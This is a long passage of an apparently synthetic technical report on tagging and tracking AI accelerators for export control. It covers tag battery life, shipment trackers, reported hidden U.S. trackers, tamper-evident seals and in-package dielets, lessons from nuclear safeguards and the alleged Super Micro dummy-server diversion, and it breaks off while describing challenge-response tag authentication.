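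A common coin cell holds about 225 milliamp-hours (mAh). Suppose a tag draws 3 microamps asleep and uses 50 microcoulombs per message, as a radio drawing 10 milliamps for 5 milliseconds would. Sending one message a minute adds 0.83 microamps, for an average current of 3.83 microamps. Ignoring self-discharge, the cell lasts about 6.7 years. Sending one every 2 seconds adds 25 microamps instead, and the cell lasts about 11 months.

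The table compares the coin cell with a 2,400 mAh lithium cell about the size of an AA battery.

| Time between messages | 225 mAh, no self-discharge | 2,400 mAh, no self-discharge | 2,400 mAh, losing 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.9 years | 9.8 years | 8.2 years |
| 10 seconds | 3.2 years | 34 years | 20 years |
| 1 minute | 6.7 years | 71 years | 29 years |
| 1 hour | 8.5 years | 91 years | 32 years |

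Going from one message a minute to one an hour adds less than two years to the coin cell's life, because even at one message a minute the tag uses most of its charge while asleep. Sleep and messages use equal amounts of charge when the interval is *Q*/*S*, about 17 seconds here. Even if the tag never transmitted, the coin cell would be flat after 8.6 years. To make the tag last ten years, a designer would have to reduce the sleep current or fit a bigger cell.

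The charge per message matters more if the tag has to do cryptography. At 500 microcoulombs a message, the coin cell would last only 2.3 years if the tag sent one message a minute, but about 8 years if it sent one an hour.

Self-discharge shortens a coin cell's life only slightly at room temperature. If the cell loses 1% of its capacity a year, its life falls from 6.7 years to 6.3. As a rule of thumb, the loss doubles with every 10°C, so in the air behind a rack, 20°C warmer, the cell would last about 5.3 years. An old cell is also less able to supply the short burst of current the radio needs, so the tag may reset while some charge remains. If only 80% of the original capacity is usable, the cell's life falls from 6.7 years to 5.4, even without self-discharge.

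For the larger cell, self-discharge of 2% a year is equivalent to a drain of about 5.5 microamps, more than the tag itself draws at one message a minute. The 20 to 30 years that the formula still gives is unreliable because seals and chemicals age. A more realistic limit for a good lithium cell is 10 to 20 years.

### Does the battery outlast the accelerator?

Large cloud companies have generally depreciated their servers over about five or six years. A tag that sends one message a minute runs on a coin cell for roughly that long, but heat and ageing leave little margin.

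Export controls may apply for longer than the accountants' estimate. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), an affidavit by a BIS special agent, describes an alleged attempt to smuggle 85 Nvidia A100 GPUs out of the United States in mid-2025, about five years after Nvidia launched that model. The GPUs were still worth about $663,000, or $7,800 each. A tag meant to cover an accelerator for as long as smugglers want it should therefore have the larger cell. A passive tag has no battery, so it can keep responding until its chip, antenna or glue fails.

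If one reading a day is enough to catch a diverted accelerator, a fixed reader can wait for a tag that transmits once a minute or even once an hour, so battery life constrains the reporting interval less. Inspectors on foot need more frequent transmissions. Someone walking at 1 metre per second past a tag with a 10 m range is within range for 20 seconds, and has a one-in-three chance of receiving a message if the tag transmits once a minute. If it transmits every 2 seconds, the inspector receives about ten messages, but the coin cell runs out within a year. Some active tags avoid this by staying silent until a reader sends a wake-up signal, although listening for that signal also uses charge.

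### How shipment trackers find and report their position

A shipment tracker may combine several ways of finding its position, since none of them works everywhere.

**Satellite positioning** is the most precise method outdoors. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and the tracker uses the signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite. It needs four satellites because it has to solve for its three coordinates and the error in its own cheap clock. A clock error of a millionth of a second would make each distance wrong by 300 m. After a long sleep, the receiver has to collect new orbit data from the satellites, which takes about half a minute unless it can get the data over the phone network.

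In **phone-mast positioning**, the tracker records the identifiers broadcast by the masts it can receive, and a server looks up the masts' locations. This method is less precise than satellite positioning, particularly in the countryside, where masts are far apart, but it doesn't need a view of the sky.

**Wi-Fi positioning** works similarly, using the identifiers of nearby wireless routers. In a town it can locate a tracker to within tens of metres, even indoors. It fails where there are no routers, as at sea, and it can give the wrong location if somebody has moved a router since the database last recorded it.

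The tracker then has to send the result. Its modem finds a mast, joins the network and transmits a short message. The first two steps often take more energy than the message itself. Abroad, the tracker also needs a roaming agreement with a local operator. If it has no signal, it can store its positions and send them later, unless someone finds it first. Some trackers report by satellite instead, which works at sea but again requires a reasonably clear view of the sky.

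For each report, a tracker might run a satellite receiver at 30 milliamps for 40 seconds and a modem at an average of 90 milliamps for 20 seconds. Each report would then use about 3 coulombs (0.83 mAh), or 60,000 times the charge of the simple tag's message. A 2,400 mAh battery could supply about 2,900 such reports, enough for about 120 days at one an hour or 20 days at one every 10 minutes.

The battery lasts much longer if the reporting interval can change. A tracker that draws 50 microamps when asleep and reports hourly for the first 30 days, then daily, would last more than two years. It could return to hourly reports for a while if a motion sensor detected that the crate had moved. Leaving out satellite positioning would also save charge. If the tracker sent only network reports, at 0.5 mAh each, it could report hourly for about 200 days.

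These lifetimes are long enough for most journeys, but a diversion can take longer to discover. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* dates the shipment of the Gigabyte system to late 2025, about a year before Bloomberg traced it to Shanghai from serial numbers in Chinese documents. The battery of a tracker reporting hourly from the factory onward would have run out months before then. The tracker might still have revealed the diversion sooner, if the system reached Shanghai within the first 120 days. Gigabyte believes it made further small shipments to the same Malaysian customer after that one, and an early warning could have prevented them.

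### Steel boxes, aircraft and data halls

Satellite signals reach the ground at about −130 dBm, one ten-thousandth of the weakest signal that the UHF reader in the earlier example could decode. Receivers can detect them only because they search for a known pattern, and have perhaps 20 to 30 dB to spare. A closed steel container can easily weaken the signal by more than that. Phone signals are much stronger, so some may get in around the door seals, but a tracker deep in a stack of containers may be out of contact for a whole voyage.

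Poor reception also shortens the battery's life, because the tracker keeps searching for a signal. If the satellite receiver runs for three minutes before timing out and the modem searches for one minute, each failed attempt uses about 3 mAh. At one attempt an hour, the 2,400 mAh battery would last about 33 days instead of 120. A well-designed tracker tries less often after several failures, which leaves longer gaps in its record.

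A tracker gets a better signal on the outside of a box, but people can see it there. Putting it inside a server makes it harder to find, but the server's metal case blocks most of the signal, because the ventilation holes are only a few millimetres wide and phone signals have wavelengths of roughly 10 to 40 cm. Trackers approved for aircraft normally detect take-off and switch off their transmitters until landing, so they send no reports during a flight.

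Satellite positioning usually fails inside a data hall. Phone reception depends on the building, and the racks weaken any signal that gets inside. A tracker's last good position will often be the loading bay, which may be all an investigator needs. But that position can't show that the servers stayed in the building, so for hardware in use the verifier has to rely on short-range tags or on the chip itself.

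### Why a reported position is weak evidence of compliance

A holder who knows about a tracker can fake the satellite signals around it or, more easily, move the chips and leave the tracker in the authorised warehouse, where it will keep reporting its position accurately. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes dummy servers that the defendants allegedly staged to mislead inspectors, and these would be an obvious place to put the tracker. Somebody who can extract the tracker's keys or change its software can send any coordinates they like, wherever the tracker is.

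Comparing several sources of position makes a location harder to fake. If a tracker reports a satellite position in Johor but the phone network's records show that a mast in Shenzhen carried the message, the two conflict. The network operator's record is the most useful source because the holder does not write it. However, obtaining it requires the operator's cooperation, and a Chinese operator may not help an American agency enforce export controls. Comparing sources also does not help if the tracker is in Johor but the servers are elsewhere.

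A tracker report from a forbidden place is much better evidence than one from a permitted place, because a smuggler has good reason to fake a position in Malaysia and none to fake one in Shenzhen. A report from Shenzhen probably means that the goods are there, or at least that somebody has taken the tracker or its packaging there. Trackers are therefore more useful for detecting diversion than for certifying that it has not happened. They also work best when the holder doesn't know about them.

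### The hidden American trackers of 2025

Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025) reprints the Reuters report of 13 August 2025 on hidden trackers in chip shipments. Two sources with direct knowledge said the authorities used trackers only in shipments under investigation, to detect diversion and help build cases against those who profited from it. Five other people, all working in the AI server supply chain, said they knew of trackers in shipments of servers from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro, with chips from Nvidia and AMD.

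The trackers were usually in the packaging. Two of the supply-chain sources said a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and even inside the servers. Another source had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers, some about the size of a smartphone. Phone batteries commonly hold 4,000 to 5,000 mAh, so on the assumptions above a tracker of that size could report hourly for 200 to 250 days. This is only an inference from the size, since Reuters gives no battery capacity or reporting interval.

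BIS is typically involved, according to the sources, and Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI may take part. Agents sometimes install trackers with administrative approval alone and sometimes get a warrant. Having a warrant makes it easier to use the information in a criminal case. The authorities may tell a company that is not under suspicion about the tracker, or may install it without the company's knowledge. The method dates back to at least 1985, when customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a crate of controlled equipment from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracking device in it.

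Reuters could not establish how often the authorities had used trackers in chip cases or when they began. Its supply-chain sources did not know who installed the trackers or where along the route. In January 2025, Reuters had reported that the United States had traced organised chip smuggling through Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but it was unclear whether trackers were involved. Reuters did not mention any seizure or conviction that resulted from a tracker. It also gave no failure rate, so its account does not show how well trackers work on AI hardware.

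No company or agency has confirmed the account either. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations declined to comment, and the Commerce Department did not respond. Dell said it was not aware of any such government initiative, and Super Micro would not discuss its security practices, as Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) also reports. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." This is compatible with the Reuters account, which attributes the trackers to the government. Coverage such as Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) repeats Reuters's findings, so it should not count as independent confirmation. Still, two sources with direct knowledge, and five more from a different part of the business, make the basic claim fairly credible.

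Smugglers evidently believe that some shipments contain trackers. Two of the sources, both resellers in China, said they regularly searched diverted servers for them. In August 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, whose California company allegedly shipped chips to China illegally. According to Reuters, an affidavit in that case quotes a message to Yang about servers containing Nvidia H200 chips: "Pay attention to see if there is a tracker on it".

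Smugglers may remove a tracker without looking for it, because they often repack the goods. Fox's affidavit describes a warehouse in New Jersey where workers opened boxes of Nvidia hardware, covered or replaced the labels with those of an apparently invented brand, "Sandkyan", and put new tape over the anti-tampering tape. Workers had tested and repackaged earlier shipments before the warehouse stacked them on new pallets. Agents found few shipping documents at the site, two of them among discarded packaging. A tracker in that packaging would have kept reporting from New Jersey. Fox News' *Feds charge 3 in $2.5b scheme to smuggle US AI tech* describes a similar allegation in the Super Micro case, that a company in Southeast Asia repackaged servers in unmarked boxes before sending them to China.

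A tracker inside the server would survive a change of box, but investigators have other ways to follow a shipment. In the case of the 85 A100s, an employee working with the authorities sent them photographs of the boxes and the shipping document. Fox writes that agents tracked the GPUs from an office in Virginia to a warehouse in New Jersey, but doesn't say how. Within days, the destination in the paperwork changed from Germany to Taiwan. BIS detained the shipment before its flight, which was booked for 8 June 2025. An informant and freight records were enough in this case, though a tracker may have helped. A tracker would be most useful where investigators have no informant, or after the goods have left the country.

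The trackers themselves probably wouldn't be too expensive to put on every shipment, although Tom's Hardware thinks that putting several in every server going through customs would be prohibitively expensive. The 27 servers in the indictment that Outlook India describes were worth about $280,000 each, so a tracker costing, say, $100 would add less than 0.04%. Following up thousands of alarms would cost far more than the trackers.

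### What a missed report means

A missing report from a tracker is as ambiguous as a missing tag reading, because the verifier cannot tell whether the battery is flat, a steel container is blocking the signal, or someone has removed the tracker.

Information sent before a tracker goes silent can help explain why it stopped reporting. If each report includes the battery's voltage, the verifier can estimate when the battery will run out, and a tracker that goes silent with 80% of its charge left is unlikely to have a flat battery. If the last reported position was at a port, a shipping container is probably blocking the signal. A tracker with battery-backed tamper sensing can sometimes send a warning as somebody opens the case. These measures help little against a holder who first wraps the whole crate in foil, because the foil blocks the warning too.

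The agreed deadline for acting on a tracker's silence, whatever the cause, should be long enough that ordinary failures seldom exceed it. Suppose 1,000 trackers report hourly and each report has a 10% chance of being lost. If the verifier raises an alarm after three missed reports in a row, there will be about 7,900 false alarms a year, compared with about eight if it waits for six. These figures assume that losses are independent, but at sea or in a badly placed warehouse, consecutive reports fail for the same reason. The holder should declare such silences in advance, with a route and an expected arrival time, and the deadline can then run from that time.

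Even a short deadline leaves time to move chips abroad. In six hours a lorry can get from Singapore to well beyond Kuala Lumpur, and a cargo aircraft can reach southern China in about four. The deadline can't prevent the move, but it gives investigators a chance to start while the freight records are recent and before the trading company has closed.

For tags on installed servers, the deadline can be days instead of hours, since an accelerator that leaves for one night can do little computing while it is away. If 1% of batteries fail early each year, a holder with 1,000 tagged servers can plausibly blame batteries for ten silent tags a year, which would account for 80 accelerators at eight per server. If the verifier excused a fixed number of failures, the holder could smuggle accelerators up to that limit, so someone should inspect each silent tag in person, or at least a random selection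 that the holder can't predict.

### Replacing batteries

Replacing a tag's battery costs little compared with the hardware the tag is attached to. If a site has 10,000 tags and each takes 10 minutes, the job takes about 1,670 hours, or roughly 42 working weeks for one person. At $100 an hour, labor costs about $17 per tag, plus the battery, every five years or so.

Getting access to the tags is the harder part. Reaching a tag inside a server may require taking the server out of service, and if that server is one of thousands working on the same training run, the operator will want to wait for planned maintenance. The operator may also require outside inspectors to have an escort near its customers' equipment. If the site is abroad, each round of replacements may need visas and the host government's consent.

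Replacing a battery also gives the chip holder an opportunity to cheat. The work may require breaking the tag's seal, and a technician has a few minutes with both the tag and the server open. If the holder's staff do the work alone, they can move the tag to another machine, copy its contents or falsely report that it was faulty. The verifier therefore has to do the work, watch it or inspect every seal afterwards. It is probably simpler to replace the whole tag than to open it, and to record the old and new identifiers in the registry at the same visit.

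The easiest solution is to avoid having to replace the battery. On the assumptions above, a 2,400 mAh cell can power one message every 10 seconds for longer than most accelerators remain in use, so the maker could seal it in if the tag has room for a cell of that size. If the battery failed early, a passive tag beside the battery-powered one would still identify the server to an inspector.

A tracker on a shipment may be out of reach until the goods arrive. An openly declared tracker can go back to the sender for recharging, but a hidden one gets a single charge and may use part of it in a warehouse before the crate moves. Its installers have to choose the reporting schedule without knowing how long the goods will wait or where they will go. A motion sensor can keep the tracker asleep until someone lifts the crate, which saves most of the charge for the journey.

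## Attaching a tag so that removal shows

A tag is useless if someone has moved it from its server to an empty shelf, so its attachment has to prevent removal or reveal it. A tamper-resistant attachment is hard to undo, while a tamper-evident one may be easy to undo but leaves a trace that an inspector can find later. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 mechanisms for overseeing AI hardware and argues that regulators should aim for tamper evidence, as nuclear inspectors do, instead of absolute tamper-proofing. That is the realistic aim for tags too, because the holder has the hardware for years and can work on it in private, but it requires someone to return and check for traces.

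### Crate, rack, server, board or chip

A tag placed closer to the chip is better evidence about the chip, but it is harder to read and complicates repairs.

| Where the tag is | What an intact binding shows | How easily an inspector can read it | Effect on cooling and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate | The crate is here, and unopened if a seal covers the lid | Easily, from outside | None, but the tag's job ends at unpacking |
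| Rack | The rack frame is here | Easily | None, since staff can swap every server without touching the tag |
| Server chassis | The metal case is here, with its contents only if a seal covers the lid | Easily, if the tag is on the outside | Little if the tag is clear of the vents, but internal repairs break the seal |
| Circuit board | The board is here | Usually only with the lid off | The tag must stay clear of the coolers |
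| Chip package | The chip itself is here | Only with a reader almost touching the package | The tag can't sit between chip and cooler |

A tag on a rack provides almost no evidence about the accelerators inside. A locked rack with a seal across the door is more useful because one seal covers every server, but repairing any of them means breaking the seal. A tag on the outside of a server chassis should be enough to detect the diversion of whole servers, which is what happened in most of the cases described earlier. It would not detect someone removing the accelerators and leaving the chassis in place.

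As with changing batteries, most of the time goes into reaching the tags. A site with 10,000 accelerators, eight to a server, has 1,250 servers. An inspector could read tags on the outside of all of them in about 21 hours, at one minute per server. Reading tags on the boards inside would take more than 400 hours if reaching the boards took 20 minutes per server.

A tag cannot go in the most obvious place on the chip, between the silicon and its cooler, because it would block the heat. Nvidia's H100 gives off up to 700 watts, mostly through about 8 square centimetres of silicon. Ordinary plastic conducts heat at about 0.2 watts per metre per degree, so a plastic label 0.05 mm thick would add a temperature difference of roughly 200°C, and the chip would shut down almost at once. A package tag therefore has to sit on the rim, or inside the package away from the heat's path. Even there, the glue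 has to withstand years of high temperatures.

### How often technicians open servers for good reasons

Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year, which comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. At that rate, a site with 10,000 accelerators would replace about 45 a year, or nearly one a week. Each replacement is a legitimate reason to break the binding between a tag and an accelerator, and it needs a re-tagging record. The record should give the old and new tag identifiers, the serial numbers of both accelerators, the time, who did the work and where the failed accelerator went.

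The estimate of 45 replacements a year is rough, because 0.45% of the study's 1,056 GPUs is fewer than five a year. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), another version of the study, covers 1,168 GPUs over 855 days. If the rate comes from a similar period, it is based on about 11 replacements. With a count that small, the true figure for the larger site could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 a year. Delta's H100s were also new and averaged only about 20% utilization, so a company that runs its accelerators day and night may replace more of them.

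Most GPU faults don't require opening a server. Cui and colleagues describe errors that staff clear by resetting the GPU or rebooting the machine. Staff replace a GPU when it repeatedly runs out of spare memory rows to substitute for faulty ones. But chassis seals would break more than 45 times a year, because fans, power supplies and network cards also fail. If technicians replaced an eight-accelerator board as a unit, 45 failures would mean new registry entries for 360 accelerators.

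With 45 expected replacements a year, the actual number varies by about seven either way, so five accelerators that the holder falsely reported as broken would not stand out in the annual total. The verifier therefore has to match every opening to a particular failed part. It is safest if the holder must keep the part until an inspector has seen it, or return it to the manufacturer, who can confirm what arrived.

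### Labels that break and loops that hold

The cheapest way to attach a tag so that removal shows is to use a label with a weak layer. The glue is stronger than this layer, so peeling splits the label and leaves part of it behind. In a radio tag, the split breaks the antenna and the tag stops responding. A tag on a server's metal case needs a spacer behind the antenna, so the designer also has to make sure that the antenna still breaks with the spacer in place.

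Because a silent tag may just have failed, some tag chips have two extra contacts for a thin conducting loop, which the installer runs across a seam such as the edge of a lid. When a reader powers the tag, the chip tests the loop and reports whether it is intact. Opening the lid breaks the loop, but the tag can still identify itself, so the inspector knows which server to look at.

To fit a loop seal, the installer threads a wire or an optical fibre through holes in two parts that have to separate before anyone can reach the contents, then fastens the ends in a small seal body. If the seal body contains the tag, nobody can remove the tag without opening the loop. Crates and rack doors usually have somewhere to put a loop, but server lids often don't, so the manufacturer would have to add matching holes in the lid and the case. If the accelerator boards can come out another way, the loop should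 also pass through whatever holds them in place.

Vulnerability testers have defeated most kinds of seal they have tried, often quickly and with inexpensive tools. A seal's value therefore depends heavily on how well inspectors know the signs of tampering.

### Tags inside the chip package

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, went furthest towards making the tag part of the chip. Its SHIELD programme was meant to keep counterfeit chips out of military electronics. Bernstein, Kane and Lantman (2018), in *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology*, illustrate the problem with a single component of the Joint Strike Fighter that changes hands 15 times before final installation.

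The programme produced a radio chip 100 micrometres square, smaller than a grain of fine sand, which its engineers call a dielet. SRI International's version was a passive tag 30 micrometres thick that carried a secret key to prove its identity. Kane, Braun and colleagues explain in *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD)* that it could fit inside another chip's package because its two antennas were on the chip itself, whereas an ordinary radio tag has a much larger external antenna. The user held a reader against the package, and a remote server checked the tag's response. The whole exchange took one or two seconds.

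According to DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense*, the design included mechanical processing to make the dielet too fragile to remove intact, and unpowered sensors to record attempts to de-solder the host chip, open its package or image it. In AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, programme manager Serge Leef says that a dielet would either self-destruct on removal or set off its sensors. He gives no figures for how often this worked. A de-soldering sensor must also tolerate the heat of the original soldering, or someone must record its state after that step.

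Cost was not the obstacle, since Leef put it at less than one cent per dielet, compared with 25 cents or more for existing security devices. Chorosinski, an engineer at Northrop Grumman, gave a target of about one cent for his company's version. These figures exclude installation. In SRI's business model, the chipmaker would send its products to a separate facility, which would fit the dielets and send the products on. The verifier would have to trust the people working at this extra stop in the supply chain.

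SHIELD's short range is more of a problem for accelerators. As with other magnetically coupled tags, a dielet's range is limited by the size of its antennas, which are at most a tenth of a millimetre across. Leef describes touching the chip with a wand or holding the wand very close, but on an installed accelerator the cooler may be in the way. USPTO.report's *On-chip RF interrogation for heterogeneous RFIDS* reproduces a patent with a possible solution, in which the host chip contains its own reader, permanently aligned with the dielet, and an external port for the results. An inspector could then plug in a cable without removing the cooler. But the reader has to be designed into the chip, so this would not help with existing accelerators. For those, the nearest option is to glue the dielet to the surface of the chip with epoxy, which Bernstein and colleagues mention.

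SRI showed its dielet in a package containing a Xilinx FPGA, a reprogrammable chip, which is a quite different setting from an accelerator under a heavy cooler. IndustryTap reports awards of $12.3 million to Northrop Grumman, $6.8 million to SRI and $4.1 million to Draper Laboratory. By about 2019, Leef said the technology had reached readiness level 6, which normally means a working prototype in a realistic setting, and DARPA was looking for organisations to adopt it. DARPA now lists the programme as complete and names no product that uses the dielet.

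For export control, the great advantage of a tag in the package is that a smuggler can't leave it behind in the authorised hall while sending the chip abroad. But the tag doesn't prevent the chip from being moved. The dielet would work just as well in Shenzhen, but nobody there would be reading it for the verifier.

### Tags that read their own glue

Another approach uses the bond itself as the identifier. It relies on a physically unclonable surface, which has a random microscopic pattern that is easy to measure but impractical to reproduce. Whoever attaches the tag records the pattern, and inspectors compare the surface with that record at each later check.

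Engineers at MIT built a tag of this kind by mixing microscopic metal particles into the glue on its back, according to MIT News' *This tiny, tamper-proof ID tag can authenticate almost anything*. Terahertz waves, which have frequencies between those of microwaves and infrared light, pass through the tag's chip and bounce off the particles. Peeling the tag off disturbs the glue, so the pattern of reflections should no longer match the original, even if someone sticks the tag back in the same place.

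According to TechEBlog's *MIT Tamper-Proof ID Tag Tetrahertz Waves*, MIT's terahertz tag covers 4 square millimetres and is powered by light, and a machine-learning model matched glue patterns with more than 99% accuracy. Sumability's *MIT Develops Tiny, Tamper-Proof Product Tag Using Terahertz Waves* gives a reading range of a few centimetres and says the tag is cheaper than traditional radio tags, but doesn't give a price. Innovation Toronto's *An ID tag that can reveal with near perfect accuracy* adds that the sensor must face the tag to within 10 degrees. The team left these limitations to future work, so the tag was still a research prototype. A few centimetres would be enough for an inspector to read a tag on the outside of a server, and a simple bracket could hold the sensor at the right angle.

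Researchers at Purdue University made the pattern by embedding gold nanoparticles in the chip's packaging. They photographed it through a microscope and trained an AI model to tell tampering from natural wear (Dumé, 2024, *AI-assisted photonic detector identifies fake semiconductor chips*). The system verified a pattern in 80 milliseconds with nearly 98% accuracy. It has no radio link, so an inspector has to bring a microscope to the package. The team planned to develop the method for industry. Dumé notes that security marks of this kind can degrade if they get too hot, and can rub off if they are on the surface of the packaging. Both are likely enough inside a server that somebody should test the marks there first.

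Even these accuracies could produce many false alarms at a large site. If all the errors were false alarms, one round of 10,000 tags would produce 100 of them at 99% accuracy and 200 at 98%, compared with only about 45 genuine replacements in the whole year. Repeating the measurement would remove errors caused by a badly held sensor, but not those caused by aged glue.

Nuclear engineers have considered the same idea. *A new concept for safeguarding and labeling of long-term stored waste* (2014) describes a tag made of transparent adhesive containing reflective particles, which the inspector illuminates with several lights. The engineers expected difficulties on casks of radioactive material, partly because of the bulky reader and partly because of gamma radiation outside the cask. Radiation is not a problem in a data hall, but the reader might be hard to use in the narrow space between a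 server and the rack above it.

### What a battery adds to a seal

A passive tag has no power between readings, so it can report that a loop is broken but not when someone broke it. Detecting tampering with a passive tag therefore depends on lasting changes, such as a torn antenna, disturbed glue or a changed state in SHIELD's unpowered sensors.

A tag with a battery can monitor its loop continuously using a modest amount of charge. The earlier coin-cell tag lasted about 6.7 years at one message a minute. If each check of the loop uses one microcoulomb, checking once a second shortens that to 5.3 years. At ten checks a second, the coin cell would last less than two years and the AA-sized cell about 14 years, allowing for self-discharge.

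Such a tag can also log when the loop opened and closed. A cheap quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by about ten minutes a year, which is accurate enough to compare the log with repair records. Inspectors could treat an opening that matches a repair ticket as routine and visit the site after one that doesn't, such as an opening at three in the morning with no ticket. This would avoid many disputes over the 45 or so replacements a year at the example site.

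The strongest response to tampering is for the tag to erase its secret key. The tag can hold the key in memory that needs constant power, and cut that power when the loop opens. Closing the loop again does not restore the key, so the tag fails its next identity check with a reader. The inspector doesn't have to spot a scratch or trust a log.

A dead battery also erases the key. If 1% of tags fail early each year, as assumed earlier, 12 or 13 of the tags on 1,250 servers would appear tampered with each year, though voltage reports would warn of most of these failures. A sensible design would also put the battery-backed tag in a passive binding that breaks when the tag is removed, so that an inspector still has physical evidence to examine when the electronics have failed.

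A loop detects tampering only at the seam it crosses, and someone might get in elsewhere. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) proposes radio-based tamper detection for a whole computing system. Radio waves reflect around the inside of a metal case, so moving or adding a component changes the signal that a receiver picks up. This also needs continuous power, so it suits a running server better than one in a crate.

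### Seals in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used seals for decades to check whether anyone has opened containers or equipment between inspections. Its traditional metal seal has two small caps that snap together over the ends of a wire loop. Technicians record unique marks inside the caps before the seal is used. At the next inspection, an inspector removes the seal and sends it to headquarters, where staff compare the marks with the record. The method is cheap and needs no power, but the result isn't available during the inspection, and the inspector has to fit a new seal.

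The IAEA also has seals that inspectors can check on the spot. One uses a loop of many optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, so light shone into one end leaves the other in a unique pattern, which the inspector photographs. A battery-powered electronic seal sends pulses of light through a fibre and records the time of each opening and closing. The agency uses both powered and unpowered seals, which suggests that neither type is best everywhere.

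Argonne National Laboratory's ARG-US system is closer to what a verifier of accelerators would want. It uses active radio tags on drums of nuclear material, with sensors for the seal, temperature, humidity and shock. The tag fits over the drum's lid bolts, and its seal sensor responds if somebody loosens them. In April 2008, Argonne tested the system on a week-long road journey of about 1,700 miles with 14 empty drums. The tags reported through a vehicle link while staff staged incidents to set off alarms. This was a good test of whether the equipment worked on a lorry, but it did not test the system against smugglers, since everybody involved was cooperating.

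Experience from nuclear safeguards applies only partly to data centres. A drum may stay closed for years, so a broken seal is unusual and gets attention, but staff at a large AI site have good reason to open a server nearly every week. IAEA inspectors also have agreed rights of access, which a private auditor in Malaysia may not have. Battery life is less of a problem for accelerators. *A new concept for safeguarding and labeling of long-term stored waste* gives the life of lithium batteries, usually less than five years, as a drawback of active tags, but waste canisters need labels for far longer than an accelerator stays in use.

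Nuclear inspectors sometimes guard items without sealing each one. Avellar and Grunewald describe a system that combines cameras with laser scanners to form a virtual perimeter around guarded items and detect any unauthorised movement. A perimeter like this around a few rows of racks might replace hundreds of seals, and technicians could open the servers inside without breaking a seal. The holder would have to accept the verifier's cameras in its data hall.

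### The replica servers in the Super Micro case

A 2026 criminal case shows what a binding on AI hardware may have to withstand. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro used a Southeast Asian company as a front for buyers in China. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million of them allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

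Prosecutors say the defendants tried to hide this by staging thousands of the non-working dummy servers where the company was supposed to be storing the real ones. Some stood in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. Prosecutors say the men reused some for a Commerce Department inspection, and that surveillance cameras recorded two people moving labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes beforehand. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

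One of the three, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Prosecutors described the third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, as a fugitive when they announced the indictment. The company is not a defendant (Supermicro, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026).

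If the allegations are right, a radio tag in an ordinary sticker would have been no better than the serial numbers, because someone could have moved it to a dummy with the other labels. A label with a breakable antenna should have stopped working when someone moved it. A tag that reads the pattern in its own glue would have kept working, but the pattern would no longer have matched the registry.

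Seals on the crates might have been enough in this case. The servers were supposedly in storage, so the factory seals should still have been intact. Removing the real servers would have broken the seals, and a battery-backed seal would have recorded the date, possibly months before the audit. Crate seals would not have helped if the company had claimed that the servers were already installed.

Tags in the chip packages would have been the hardest to imitate, because a replica without the real accelerators contains nothing that can respond correctly. They would also have exposed genuine cases displayed with the accelerators removed, which tags on the chassis cannot detect. None of these ways of attaching tags would have helped if the inspector had let the company's staff read the tags.

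An inspector could also have exposed the dummies without tags, by trying to switch them on. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that equipment works and examining labels for signs of tampering. But unpacking and powering up a server might take half an hour, or 500 hours for 1,000 servers, and the warehouse may not have enough electricity to run them. Checking 1,000 crate seals at a minute each would take about 17 hours, and the inspector could then test only the servers in crates with broken seals and in a few others chosen at random.

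## Proving that a tag is genuine and close to the reader

A holder who can copy a tag can ship the server with the original still attached and leave the copy in the authorised hall, where the reader will keep logging it. Cryptography can expose the copy but not a relay, because in a relay the genuine tag sends correct answers from somewhere else over a communications link. To rule out a relay, the verifier has to measure how long each answer takes, using a reader it trusts.

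### Why a fixed number proves little

A fixed identifier is easy to copy, even if the maker stops people from changing it on a genuine tag. Impinj, for example, programs a 48-bit serial number into each M800 chip and locks it permanently, so a holder can't rewrite one genuine chip to match another. But the holder can use a programmable radio to transmit any number, and the reader can't distinguish the radio from a genuine tag.

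A fixed digital signature can be copied too. NXP's *ICODE DNA NFC Forum Type 5 Tag with AES Cryptography* describes a 13.56 MHz tag with a 32-byte "originality signature", which is evidence that NXP issued the identifier. Because the signature never changes, someone copying the tag can record both the identifier and the signature.

### Challenge and response

A tag is much harder to imitate if each reading requires a new answer that depends on a secret key. Impinj (2024) describes how this works in the M775, a UHF chip with a different key in every unit. Readers can't extract the key or change it. The exchange has four steps:

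1. The reader sends the tag a 42-bit random number, the challenge.
2. The tag combines the challenge with its secret key and a random number of its own to compute a 64-bit answer.
3. The tag returns the answer, along with its serial number if the reader asks for it.
4. The reader's operator submits the challenge and answer to Impinj's authentication service, which checks whether they match.

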